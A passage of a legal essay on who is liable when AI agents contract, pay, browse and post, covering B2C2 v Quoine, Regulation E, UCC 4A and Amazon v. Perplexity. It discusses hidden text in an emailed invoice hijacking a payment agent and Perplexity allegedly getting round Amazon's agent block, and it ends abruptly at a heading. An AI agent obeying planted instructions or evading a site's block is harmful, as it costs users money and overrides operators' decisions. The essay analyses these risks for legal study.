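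The majority judged what B2C2 knew by what its programmer, Boonen, knew. Nobody at B2C2 knew that the trades were about to happen, but the program was deterministic, so the court could work backwards from the trades to Boonen's reasons for writing it as he did. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

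Boonen's knowledge mattered from the time of programming until the contract was formed. If he had learned of the exchange's problems on 18 April and left the program running to profit from them, that knowledge would have counted, but the majority found no evidence of this. It accepted that he had chosen the fallback price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he had never considered in any detail how a trade at that price might come about. Early on the morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave this email little weight because the contracts already existed.

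Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the email was crucial. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader who knew the actual circumstances would have thought. Anyone who saw ether selling for 250 times its market price would have realised that something had gone badly wrong, as Boonen did the next morning. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that using them should not commit people to the results of an obvious breakdown. He would have allowed the trades to be set aside in equity, which can refuse relief where it would harm innocent third parties.

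That protection matters because software can quickly resell what it buys. Mance noted that B2C2's software had apparently resold slightly less than a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these resales prevented the court from undoing the original contracts, but resales might do so in another case.

The majority was more concerned with certainty. The parties had chosen a system in which they would not see the terms before the contracts were made, and letting a judge review the results would have given them a protection they had not negotiated. This is a good argument for professional traders on an exchange, who can write rules for abnormal prices in advance, but it is less persuasive for the printer owner, who had no say in the seller's terms.

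Her case would also be difficult under Mance's test, because the seller might not see anything wrong with the order. A price 250 times the market rate is almost certainly an error, but an order for 1,000 printers at the normal price could come from a school district or a growing company.

### Whose knowledge counts when the program learns?

The Singapore Court of Appeal confined this approach to deterministic programs. The trial judge had suggested that the law would need to develop for artificial intelligence that "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own". Whether or not an agent built on a language model has a mind, it lacks the connection on which the majority relied. Boonen typed in the figure of 10 bitcoin and could explain why, but no engineer typed in a rule telling the owner's agent to buy 1,000 printers.

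A second difficulty is that most businesses that deploy an AI agent today get the underlying model from someone else. Boonen was a director of B2C2, so it was natural to attribute his knowledge to the company. But if the printer seller uses an outside developer's model to accept orders, it would be odd to decide what the seller knew by questioning engineers it has never met.

One solution is to focus on what the deployer knew. The majority referred to the knowledge of the "person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's. A seller might learn from complaints that its ordering agent accepts obvious typing errors, and leave it running because the sales are profitable. The court's reasoning would cover that seller whether the agent followed fixed rules or learned from data. It would not help the first customer affected, because no one at the seller would have known about the problem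 yet.

Mance's approach would help that first customer because it depends on what a reasonable person would have recognised, not on how the program was built. It therefore suits learning systems better than the majority's test, at least where there is a clear benchmark such as a market price. The American test is already closer to Mance's, since a buyer can rely on the seller having had reason to know of her mistake, without proving that anyone at the seller actually knew.

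Modern agents could also leave a new kind of evidence in their logs. Suppose the seller's agent logged that an order for 1,000 printers was "probably a typo" and then accepted it, without any person at the seller knowing about the mistake. The seller should arguably be in no better position than if a clerk had written the same note and ignored it.

### A chatbot's promise

Sometimes the business operating the software wants to escape the contract. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a man surnamed Liang who used a Chinese AI app in June 2025 to look up university details for his sibling's college application. The app gave the wrong location for a main campus and insisted it was right. It offered to pay 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, if its answer proved wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

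CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* reports that he sued for 9,999 yuan, arguing that the false information had misled him and that the app's promise bound its operator. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to Ivy Liang, a lawyer who shares the plaintiff's surname.

Sixth Tone reported that the court rejected the promise for two reasons. An AI system has no legal status of its own, so it cannot independently express a legally binding intention, and the developer had not authorised the system to express intentions on its behalf. The lawyer Liang adds that, on the court's reasoning, an AI system cannot act as an agent or representative.

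The first reason is not enough on its own, because a shop's ordering program also has no legal status, yet the shop uses it to accept orders and expects customers to pay. The second reason is more useful because it distinguishes programs that a business sets up to make contracts from those it sets up to answer questions. A court that looked only at appearances would probably have reached the same result, since few people would reasonably take a chatbot's wager about a campus address as a serious offer from the company.

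The question is harder when a customer-service software agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a shop lets its agent offer refunds but privately instructs it not to exceed $100, and the agent promises a customer $300. The promise does not bind the shop if only actual authorisation counts, but it probably does if appearances count, because the shop put the agent there to settle complaints and the customer could not see the limit. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information, although in tort rather than contract. The case for holding the shop to the refund is strong, because the shop could have programmed its payment system to reject anything above $100, while the customer had no way of knowing she should ask about a limit.

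## Who bears the loss from a disputed payment?

Even if the buyer wins the argument about the contract, she still has to get her money back. The printer seller charged its $20,000 deposit to her saved card at once, and disputing the charge with her card company is probably the quickest way to recover it. Payment law has its own rules for account holders who deny authorising a payment, and its tests of authority differ from those in contract law.

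The rules are detailed because in these disputes the bank often has a computer record showing that someone used the right card or password, while the customer can only say that it wasn't her. When electronic payments were new, American lawmakers required receipts and regular statements and deliberately placed the loss from a stolen card on the bank, according to Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*. Congress passed the main statute, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, in 1978. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, credits the act with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments.

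### Regulation E

Regulation E puts the act into effect for accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes. Under the text and official comments in the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to do so.
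- The consumer received no benefit from it.

An exception covers anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, which can be a card, a code or any other means of accessing the account. If a consumer gives her card to a relative who spends more than she allowed, she is fully liable unless she had already told the bank that the relative's transfers were no longer authorised. The exception does not apply if someone obtained the card or code by fraud or robbery.

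The bank has the burden of proof. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 1693g. Consumer liability*, it must show either that the transfer was authorised or that the conditions for charging the consumer part of an unauthorised one are met. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets out how large that part can be when a thief has used a lost or stolen access device:

- She owes at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the loss or theft.
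- She owes at most $500 if she takes longer. Anything above the first $50 must come from transfers made after the two days, which the bank has to show that prompt notice would have prevented.
- She has no cap on transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised one, if she had still not reported it and the bank shows that a report would have prevented them.

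A consumer who waits a week to report a missing card would owe only $50 if a thief took $2,000 the day after she learned it was missing and nothing more. The Federal Reserve article *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, adds that she owes nothing if no access device was lost or stolen and she notifies the bank of the transfer within the 60-day reporting period.

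A customer's carelessness does not raise these limits. According to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a bank cannot hold a customer liable for more because she wrote her PIN on her card, and its terms cannot take away her protection because she shared her login.

### Four versions of a $2,000 transfer

Suppose the printer buyer's software agent also pays her household bills from her personal bank account, using her login. One morning she finds that $2,000 has gone out to pay for roof repairs, and she tells the bank that she didn't authorise it. The bank's records fit four explanations:

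- She sent the money herself.
- She told the agent to pay the roofer $2,000.
- She told the agent to pay a $200 deposit, and it paid the full price.
- A fraudster emailed an invoice containing hidden text, which directed the agent to the fraudster's account.

She bears the loss from the first two transfers because they are authorised. The third looks like the case of the relative who overspends, but Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and a software agent is neither. She could argue that the exception does not apply because she never furnished her login to a person.

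The consumer's argument that the transfer was unauthorised probably fails. A transfer is unauthorised only if a *person* other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is just her tool, she initiated the transfer herself. If a court instead treats the company that runs the agent as the other person, she gave that company her login. She also received a benefit if the payment reduced what she owed the roofer.

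But lawyers disagree about how settled this is. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". In its view, anyone who shares a login with a person or an AI is responsible for the resulting payments, unless the bank had received notice that the permission was withdrawn or had broken its own security procedures. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns banks that purchases by AI could dramatically increase their liability. Goodwin has the better reading of the third version, but the fourth is much more open.

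When a fraudster uses hidden text to take control of an account holder's agent and send a payment, the fraudster has no authority to make it. The account holder gets nothing from the payment and never gave the fraudster her login. The CFPB's answers cover a similar case, in which a hacker breaks into a consumer's phone and uses its payment app to send money. The Bureau treats that transfer as unauthorised.

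A bank can argue that if an agent stands in for the consumer, tricking the agent is like tricking her. The lawyer Chanté Eliaszadeh, quoted in *AI Agents Can Move Money* (Jaupi, 2026), points out that when a scammer tricks a consumer into approving a payment herself, the law usually still treats it as authorised. Eliaszadeh says that no regulator or court has resolved whether the same applies when the agent is tricked.

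Treating the agent as her tool defeats her in the third version but helps her in the fourth, because a fraudster who takes control of a tool has not persuaded its owner of anything. Her case would be stronger still if the hidden text had made the agent reveal her password and the fraudster had then used it to log in, because that is ordinary credential theft.

The bank's burden of proof helps her if nobody can tell which of the four versions is true. If all four are equally likely and the law makes her responsible for an agent that exceeds its instructions, the bank wins, as the printer seller would. If the law instead treated a transfer by such an agent as unauthorised, the probability that she must pay would be exactly 50 per cent, and the bank would lose because the party with the burden must show that its case is more likely than not.

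The bank also has to investigate properly. In a 2019 enforcement case, the CFPB found that an institution had acted unlawfully by summarily rejecting disputes from consumers who had previously dealt with the merchant. Rejecting a claim merely because the customer once let an agent log in could well be unlawful for the same reason. A bank that provisionally refunds the money has up to 45 days to investigate, and the consumer can use the money during that time under the U.S. Code. But the interaction log that might settle the dispute usually belongs to the developer, which may have no relationship with the bank.

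Revoking an agent's access can also fail to protect the consumer. Under the furnishing exception, she must notify the bank, so switching the agent off in its own app may not be enough if it stays signed in to her account and makes another payment. Even if she notifies the bank, it may struggle to act on her notice if it cannot tell the agent's logins from hers.

Some developers could take on a bank's duties. Regulation E's definition of a financial institution includes a company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfers, even if it holds no deposits. The CFPB applies this to payment apps that send money from a linked debit card. A developer that gives its users a wallet for their agents might therefore have to investigate disputed payments and observe the limits on users' liability.

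### Business transfers

If the $2,000 had left the account of the woman's company, the dispute would instead fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs commercial payment orders and which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. Under its central rule, set out in the Minnesota Statutes' *336.4A-202 Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*, if a bank and its customer have agreed on a security procedure for verifying orders, a verified order binds the customer "whether or not authorized", provided that the procedure is commercially reasonable. The bank must also prove that it acted in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written limits the customer had set.

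All four versions could therefore bind the company, and the bank doesn't need to know whether a person or software sent the order. To decide whether the procedure was commercially reasonable, the judge considers what the customer wanted, what else the bank offered, what similar banks use, and the usual size, type and frequency of the customer's orders. The procedure doesn't have to be the best available, but a bank that knows its customer pays through a software agent may find it harder to defend relying on one shared password.

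Under the New York State Senate's *Section 4-A-203. Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*, the company can shift the loss from an unauthorised order back to the bank only by proving that the order was not caused by anyone it had entrusted with payment duties, or by anyone who got into its transmitting facilities or obtained security information from a source it controlled. This applies whether or not the company was at fault. The rule closely resembles the draft UCITA rule that Kaner criticised because the customer bears the loss if nobody solves the crime.

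The official comments, reprinted in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate* (1995), answer that criticism by arguing that bank regulation will always lead to a criminal investigation and an internal one at the bank, and that the customer can use the findings. According to the comments, both investigations should be thorough because payment fraud usually involves very large sums. That is a fair assumption when $5 million is stolen, but a poor one when the dispute involves a $2,000 invoice and an agent whose working records may no longer exist.

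The rule is also hard to apply to text hidden in an email. The company could argue that the fraudster only sent an email and never obtained a password. The bank would reply that anyone who can make the company's agent send payments has gained access to the company's transmitting facilities. The bank's argument seems more convincing, because the company chose to connect the agent to both its inbox and its bank account.

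A company can protect itself better by setting payment limits in advance. The comments explain that it may give the bank a maximum amount or a list of approved payees, and the bank must respect those limits once it has had a reasonable opportunity to act on them. If the fraudster's account was not on the list and the bank paid anyway, the bank would have to refund the money. This works against hidden text because the bank enforces the limit, so text that misleads the agent does not remove it.

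### Credit cards

Different rules apply to the printer deposit if the saved card was a consumer credit card. The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit the cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the card issuer has to prove authorisation. But use counts as authorised if the person who used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the position unclear at best.

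One older case suggests that a cardholder who has shared a card with one person may bear the loss even if somebody else misused it. The Association cites *Citibank v. Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut appeal decision about a man who accepted $25 a month to let another person be a secondary user of his account. He had benefited from the arrangement, so the court would not let him claim unauthorised use, even though someone other than the secondary user may have made the charges.

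Regulation Z also lets cardholders dispute a purchase, whether or not they authorized it, if they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. If the printer buyer refuses the delivery, she might recover her deposit without establishing who placed the order. Goodwin expects some consumers to use such disputes to escape purchases they simply regret, and notes that in practice the merchant bears the loss, not the card issuer. The seller could still sue the buyer for breach of contract, since reversing a card payment does not decide whether she owed it.

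Card networks also voluntarily promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorised transactions. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents may bypass these networks to cut costs, for instance by paying with stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. Federal protections may not apply to such payments. An agent told to find the cheapest way to pay could therefore expose its user to more liability.

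### What a signed instruction proves

Visa now requires companies that provide agent payments to authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records, according to Goodwin. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is a technical way to produce such a record. In the launch version, the user signs a "mandate" with a cryptographic key, so that anyone can detect later changes to it. A user who is present for the purchase signs the exact basket and price, while one who delegates it signs conditions in advance, such as a price limit and a deadline, and the agent may buy when they are met.

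A mandate for ten printers at up to $2,000 would have clearly shown that the order for 1,000 exceeded the limit. It would be good evidence of what the user approved, when she approved it, and whether the purchase stayed within the stated limits. It would not show who was using the device that held the key, or whether the conditions captured what she meant, especially if the agent had drafted them from a remark like "get the good price".

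No list of conditions is complete. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight within every limit the passenger set, but leaves her only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. The mandate makes the purchase look authorised, though no sensible person would have wanted it. Hidden text could also steer an agent to a dishonest seller whose price is within the limit.

Even clear proof that the agent broke its limits may not help a consumer dispute a bank transfer, because the furnishing exception makes her liable for someone who exceeds the authority she gave. The same proof could be decisive in a claim against the agent's provider, which Goodwin regards as the real area of risk. Giving the agent a payment credential that stops working above $200 would be safer.

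### Regulators in 2026

American regulators have mostly not addressed these questions. The Consumer Bankers Association reported in January that federal agencies had issued no specific guidance on agent payments, and the payments company Chargeflow still found no CFPB rule or guidance in November. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Semiannual Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes an agency that is mainly revising or rescinding existing rules. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but he warned companies against using agents to escape blame.

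Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has been more active. In October, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the planned framework would cover agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. In November, the FCA published its expectations for firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) that the regulator's main concern is agents that go beyond giving information to moving money or arranging loans.

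British payment law already gives customers some help when it is unclear who made a payment. The Payment Services Regulations 2017, like the EU directive they are based on, provide that a bank's record of someone using a customer's credentials does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. But a customer can consent in advance. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on 2 December, shows how that might count against a small business whose agent obeys hidden text in an invoice. The bank could argue that the business consented when it let the agent settle invoices.

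The business might then claim under the separate British scheme that reimburses victims of payment scams. That scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, but its definition of a scam requires a fraudster to manipulate, deceive or persuade "a consumer". RUSI warns that neither scheme might cover the payment, because the fraudster deceived only software. A court or regulator could close that gap by ruling that if the agent's decision to pay counts as the customer's consent, deceiving the agent also counts as deceiving the customer.

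## Who accesses a website when a software agent clicks?

To order printers, a software agent has to access the seller's website, and the seller may have banned software agents. If the law treats the account owner as the visitor, the seller would struggle to argue that the access was unauthorized, but it may have a claim under computer access law if the visitor is the company that built the agent. Amazon has been litigating this question with Perplexity, an AI company, since 2025. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), their case produced the first federal appeals ruling on how that law applies to software agents.

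The main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress first passed in 1984 to punish hackers. It is a criminal law, but businesses can also sue under it. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, which in practice means almost any computer on the internet. It also had to show that Perplexity lacked authorisation or exceeded it, that Perplexity obtained information as a result, and that the losses came to at least $5,000 within a year. California has a similar statute, which also covers anyone who causes unpermitted access.

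### How Comet shops

Perplexity released Comet, a web browser, in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional software agent called the Assistant. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, describes what happens when a user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon:

1. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser.
2. It sends them from her computer to Perplexity's servers.
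3. The servers return instructions on how to navigate the site.
4. The browser follows the instructions, and any request to Amazon comes from her computer.

Amazon receives requests from the customer's computer, inside an account she has logged in to, and never directly from Perplexity's servers. Every browser sends websites a label, called a user-agent string, that is supposed to identify it. Amazon alleged that Comet sent Google Chrome's label, so that the Assistant looked like a person shopping with Chrome.

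Kaba (2025) wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter for Amazon, that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms. Amazon detected the Comet agent in August 2025, asked Perplexity to identify it and, when Perplexity refused, blocked it. Kaba wrote that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the label in response to the block.

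Amazon said it wanted to know when an agent is shopping because criminals might hijack the agent, and because the agent might choose a poor price or miss the chance to add an item to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied that Amazon mainly wanted shoppers to see its advertisements. Both explanations are plausible, since an agent can be a security risk and also hurt Amazon's advertising business by ignoring sponsored products.

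The borrowed label is weaker evidence of deceit than it sounds. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post, points out that the browser Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's label too, because websites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognise. Even Chrome's label contains the names of rival products. Perplexity's choice looks worse because Amazon had asked it to identify the agent. But even an honest label reading "Comet" would not have shown Amazon whether the user or the Assistant had clicked, unless it also disclosed that the Assistant was switched on.

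### The March injunction

Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, arguing in its complaint that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is just as unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Wins Preliminary Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet* reports that the injunction barred Comet's agents from password-protected Amazon accounts and required Perplexity to destroy the data it had collected through them.

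Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity accessed accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On this view, an agent's developer needs permission from both the user and the website's operator, so a customer who lets Perplexity into her account cannot overrule Amazon's decision to keep Perplexity out of its computers.

That reasoning came from *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision that Chesney relied on, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks on one page. It rewarded users for inviting friends and caused invitations to go out through Facebook. Facebook sent Power Ventures a letter telling it to stop, but the company carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states,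 held it liable even though its users had agreed to share the promotion.

Chesney had called the Amazon case close, and she delayed her order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal. By 17 March the Ninth Circuit had paused the order.

### The August ruling

On 4 August a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. Smith, writing for the panel, held that it was probably the user, with the Assistant's help, who had accessed Amazon's computers, and not Perplexity. He therefore did not decide whether a user's permission is enough.

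The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the panel read that word to mean a person. Smith wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Following the Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, he took "access" to mean entering a computer system or part of one. Perplexity did not enter Amazon's servers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

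The point about tools is less decisive than it seems, because Perplexity is a company and companies count as persons under the statute. The dispute was therefore over which of two persons was using the tool. The panel's brief reasoning on that question relied mostly on the fact that Perplexity never communicated directly with Amazon's servers.

*Power Ventures* was an awkward precedent because the opinion implied that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's computers. Smith answered that the court had assumed access without discussing it and had focused on authorisation. Perplexity was disputing access itself. The panel didn't think that *Meta v. BrandTotal*, Perplexity's preferred precedent, fitted either. In that case, a trial court had declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to its users, whereas the Assistant actively navigates the site.

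*Power Ventures* remains good law, so a developer that does enter a website's computers after a ban still can't rely on its users' consent. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls the new ruling an important step in distinguishing *Power Ventures*, though not the outright revocation some had hoped for.

The panel also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve genuine doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Because the CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, the rule favoured Perplexity even though the case was civil. Smith also worried that if Perplexity's access to Amazon was a crime, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy something there might be guilty of conspiracy or of aiding that crime.

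The California claim failed with the federal one, and the ruling on it is probably the weakest part of the opinion. The state statute defines access to include causing input to a computer, and Perplexity's instructions arguably caused the Assistant's clicks. Smith accepted that the definition might be broader but said the focus was still on the person accessing or causing the access, whom he took to be the user. He did not explain why the user and Perplexity could not both have caused the access.

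The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It expressly left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounted to entering Amazon's servers, and it declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. According to Wilson Sonsini, the claims still available include trespass to chattels (interference with another's property, here the servers), interference with Amazon's contracts, and violation of the federal ban on circumventing copyright protections.

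### Amazon's best argument

At the hearing in June, Amazon's lawyer argued that if the connection between Perplexity and the user's computer were cut, "everything stops" (as transcribed by Educated Guesswork), so the user cannot be the only one accessing the store. The user might say only "buy me the 12-pack", and Perplexity's model then chooses every click. Similarly, a shop that had barred a personal shopper would not have to let him in just because a customer had sent him with a list.

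The reply is that being necessary for a visit is different from making it. The visit also stops if an internet provider cuts the connection, but nobody thinks the provider is visiting Amazon. Educated Guesswork adds that Perplexity could ship a less powerful model that ran entirely on the user's computer. The agent would then work without a connection to Perplexity's servers, and Amazon would presumably still object.

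An internet provider doesn't choose what to click, so the comparison only partly supports Perplexity. But Perplexity would also have shaped the model's choices if the model had run on the user's machine. If shaping those choices made Perplexity the visitor, the same could be true of many companies that distribute automated software, however little contact they had with it afterwards. The ACLU's *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* makes a related objection, that Amazon's theory isn't specific to AI and would also cover other tools that automate browsing with the user's consent. The panel was probably right not to read a hacking statute that broadly.

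### When system design changes the actor

The reply to Amazon creates a difficulty for the ruling, because if it hardly matters technically where the model runs, it is odd for liability to depend on whose computer contacts the website. A user could give the Comet Assistant and one of OpenAI's dots the same instruction and get the same printers, but the dot's browser runs on OpenAI's computers, which would contact the seller's computers directly. The panel's reasoning protects a developer in that position much less, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid connecting to websites this way.

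Older cases show that the machine's location need not determine who acted. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses a copyright dispute over Cablevision's remote video recorder. Cablevision provided the recording service, but the court held that its customers made the copies because they pressed the button. A developer that runs an agent on its own computers could similarly argue that the user accesses the website. The analogy is imperfect because someone who presses "record" knows which programme she will get, while someone who asks an agent for a good price on printers may not know which shops' websites it will access.

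*Ticketmaster v. RMG*, from 2007, supports the opposite conclusion. Goldman says the facts are still unclear, but as he understands them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for quickly buying scarce tickets. It then relayed their purchase requests through many internet addresses associated with RMG, which made them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Although the brokers operated the software, Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Amazon could compare RMG's continued help to the brokers with Perplexity's release of a new version of Comet after the August 2025 block. Perplexity can answer that the new version's requests still came from each customer's own computer.

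Goldman suspects that a software provider becomes the legally relevant actor once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line", and he expects inconsistent judgments and high legal costs. Two cases still seem fairly clear. When Perplexity placed orders through accounts that it managed itself, it was surely the one using Amazon's site. A developer should also count as the one using a website if it sends a customer's browser there for its own purposes, with commands unrelated to her requests, because she would not be directing the traffic even though it came from her computer. Educated Guesswork notes that nothing in the technology prevents a developer from doing this.

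### What the ruling leaves with users

The panel cleared Perplexity, for now, by treating the user as the visitor. At least under the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA, if the printer buyer and her agent share a browser on her own computer, the visit is hers whether she or the agent clicked. If a thief took control of the agent, the same reasoning would probably make the thief the visitor, because he was using it.

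The customer's risk under the CFAA looks small. She may enter her own account, and the panel thought it unlikely that Congress meant to criminalize people who shop with the Assistant. A seller suing her would also struggle to trace $5,000 of loss to one customer. Her risk would be greater if the seller had told her directly to stop and she had then switched to a disguised agent. The court in Power Ventures said that "technological gamesmanship" is no excuse once permission has been revoked, and that principle is not obviously limited to companies.

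Breach of contract is the more realistic problem. Smith wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A seller whose terms ban agents could close a user's account or, in theory, sue her for breach. Who clicked matters again here, because she breaks the ban only if software did. The seller would have to prove that from records that may look like those of an ordinary customer using Chrome.

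Goldman worries that such terms could force ordinary people to check the rules of every site they visit. The problem is worse when an agent picks the sites. Suppose the printer buyer tells her agent to find the lowest price, and it signs in to the website of a supplier that bans agents. She may be able to argue that she never intentionally accessed that site, which would be a defence under the CFAA. Lack of intent is usually no defence to a claim for breach of contract, although the supplier would first have to show that she had agreed to its terms.

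### Amazon turns to its terms of use

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 August to rehear the case. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the panel had failed to defer to the trial judge's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court rejected the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case went back to the trial court.

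Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Muse users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon said Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent could use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

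On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which Constantin describes as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The August ruling may help Amazon claim that Perplexity interfered with its contracts, because if customers are the ones visiting the store, they are also the ones breaking its terms, and Amazon had repeatedly told Perplexity about those terms. Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, saying that server evidence contradicted what Perplexity had told the judges. If that evidence shows that Perplexity had more control over the Assistant than the panel believed, Amazon could also revive the CFAA claim, because the panel left that possibility open.

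## Is "the software did it" a defence in tort?

Tort law lets people sue someone they have no contract with. Suppose the printer seller refuses to refund the $20,000 deposit. The next night, a false claim that the seller deals in stolen printers is posted on a review site from the owner's account. Several customers cancel their orders, and the seller sues the owner for defamation, the tort of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. The owner and her software agent both use the account. She says she didn't write the post and had only told the agent to press for a refund.

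Even if the agent did it, she may be liable for how she chose, instructed or supervised it. The seller might also argue that she is liable for the agent's actions as an employer is for an employee's, or might sue the agent's developer.

### Three routes to liability

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. People breach the duty when their conduct creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, according to *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and liability. If the owner wrote the post, she may have been careless about the truth. If the agent wrote it, she may have been careless in telling it to do "whatever it takes" or in letting it publish without showing her the text.

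Vicarious liability makes employers responsible for torts that their employees commit within the scope of their jobs, even if the employers were careful. A program cannot commit a tort, so to hold the owner liable for her agent's post on this basis, a court would have to ask whether a person who wrote the same post would have been careless. It would also have to decide whether the program resembles an employee, which the Restatement of Agency defines as someone whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work. The owner can change her agent's instructions or switch it off, but she has little say in how it does the work. That makes it look more like an independent contractor, and people who hire independent contractors are usually not liable for their torts.

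In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, Gervais and Nay think employer liability can apply to software. They would use the agent's instructions to define the scope of its job, so a user who gives broader instructions takes on more liability. An instruction to press for a refund would probably cover writing an angry review.

Product liability is mainly a claim against the developer. The claimant must show that a defect in the product caused the harm. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks, so this form of product liability has much in common with negligence. Product liability would not help the seller much, because the seller's only loss from the post was financial.

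American courts also disagree about whether software is a product. Traditionally, they treated it as information or a service. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a 14-year-old boy who took his own life after becoming intensely attached to a chatbot. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed several claims to proceed, including claims about the chatbot's design. Gervais and Nay read the decision as treating a chatbot sold to consumers as a product. A California state court held that social media platforms were not products, but it allowed a negligence claim over them to continue. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software.

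The table shows how the owner's denial affects each route.

| Route | If she wrote the post | If her agent wrote it | If nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own negligence | Open, if she was careless about the truth | Open, if she was careless with the agent | Strongest if she was careless in both respects |
| Vicarious liability | Unnecessary, since the act was hers | Open only if courts extend the rule to software | Would spare the seller from proving which of them wrote it |
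| Product liability of the developer | Closed | Possible, for the right kinds of harm | Fails unless the claimant shows that software probably did it |

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that the defendant carelessly wrote the post that harmed the seller, a 35 per cent chance that her agent wrote it, and a 20 per cent chance that a thief did. If she also supervised the agent carelessly, there is an 80 per cent chance that her carelessness caused the harm, and the seller should win. If she supervised it well, the chance is only 45 per cent, and the seller should lose. If she were vicariously liable for the agent, there would be an 80 per cent chance that she was liable for the harm, however carefully she had supervised it.

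### What AB 316 takes away

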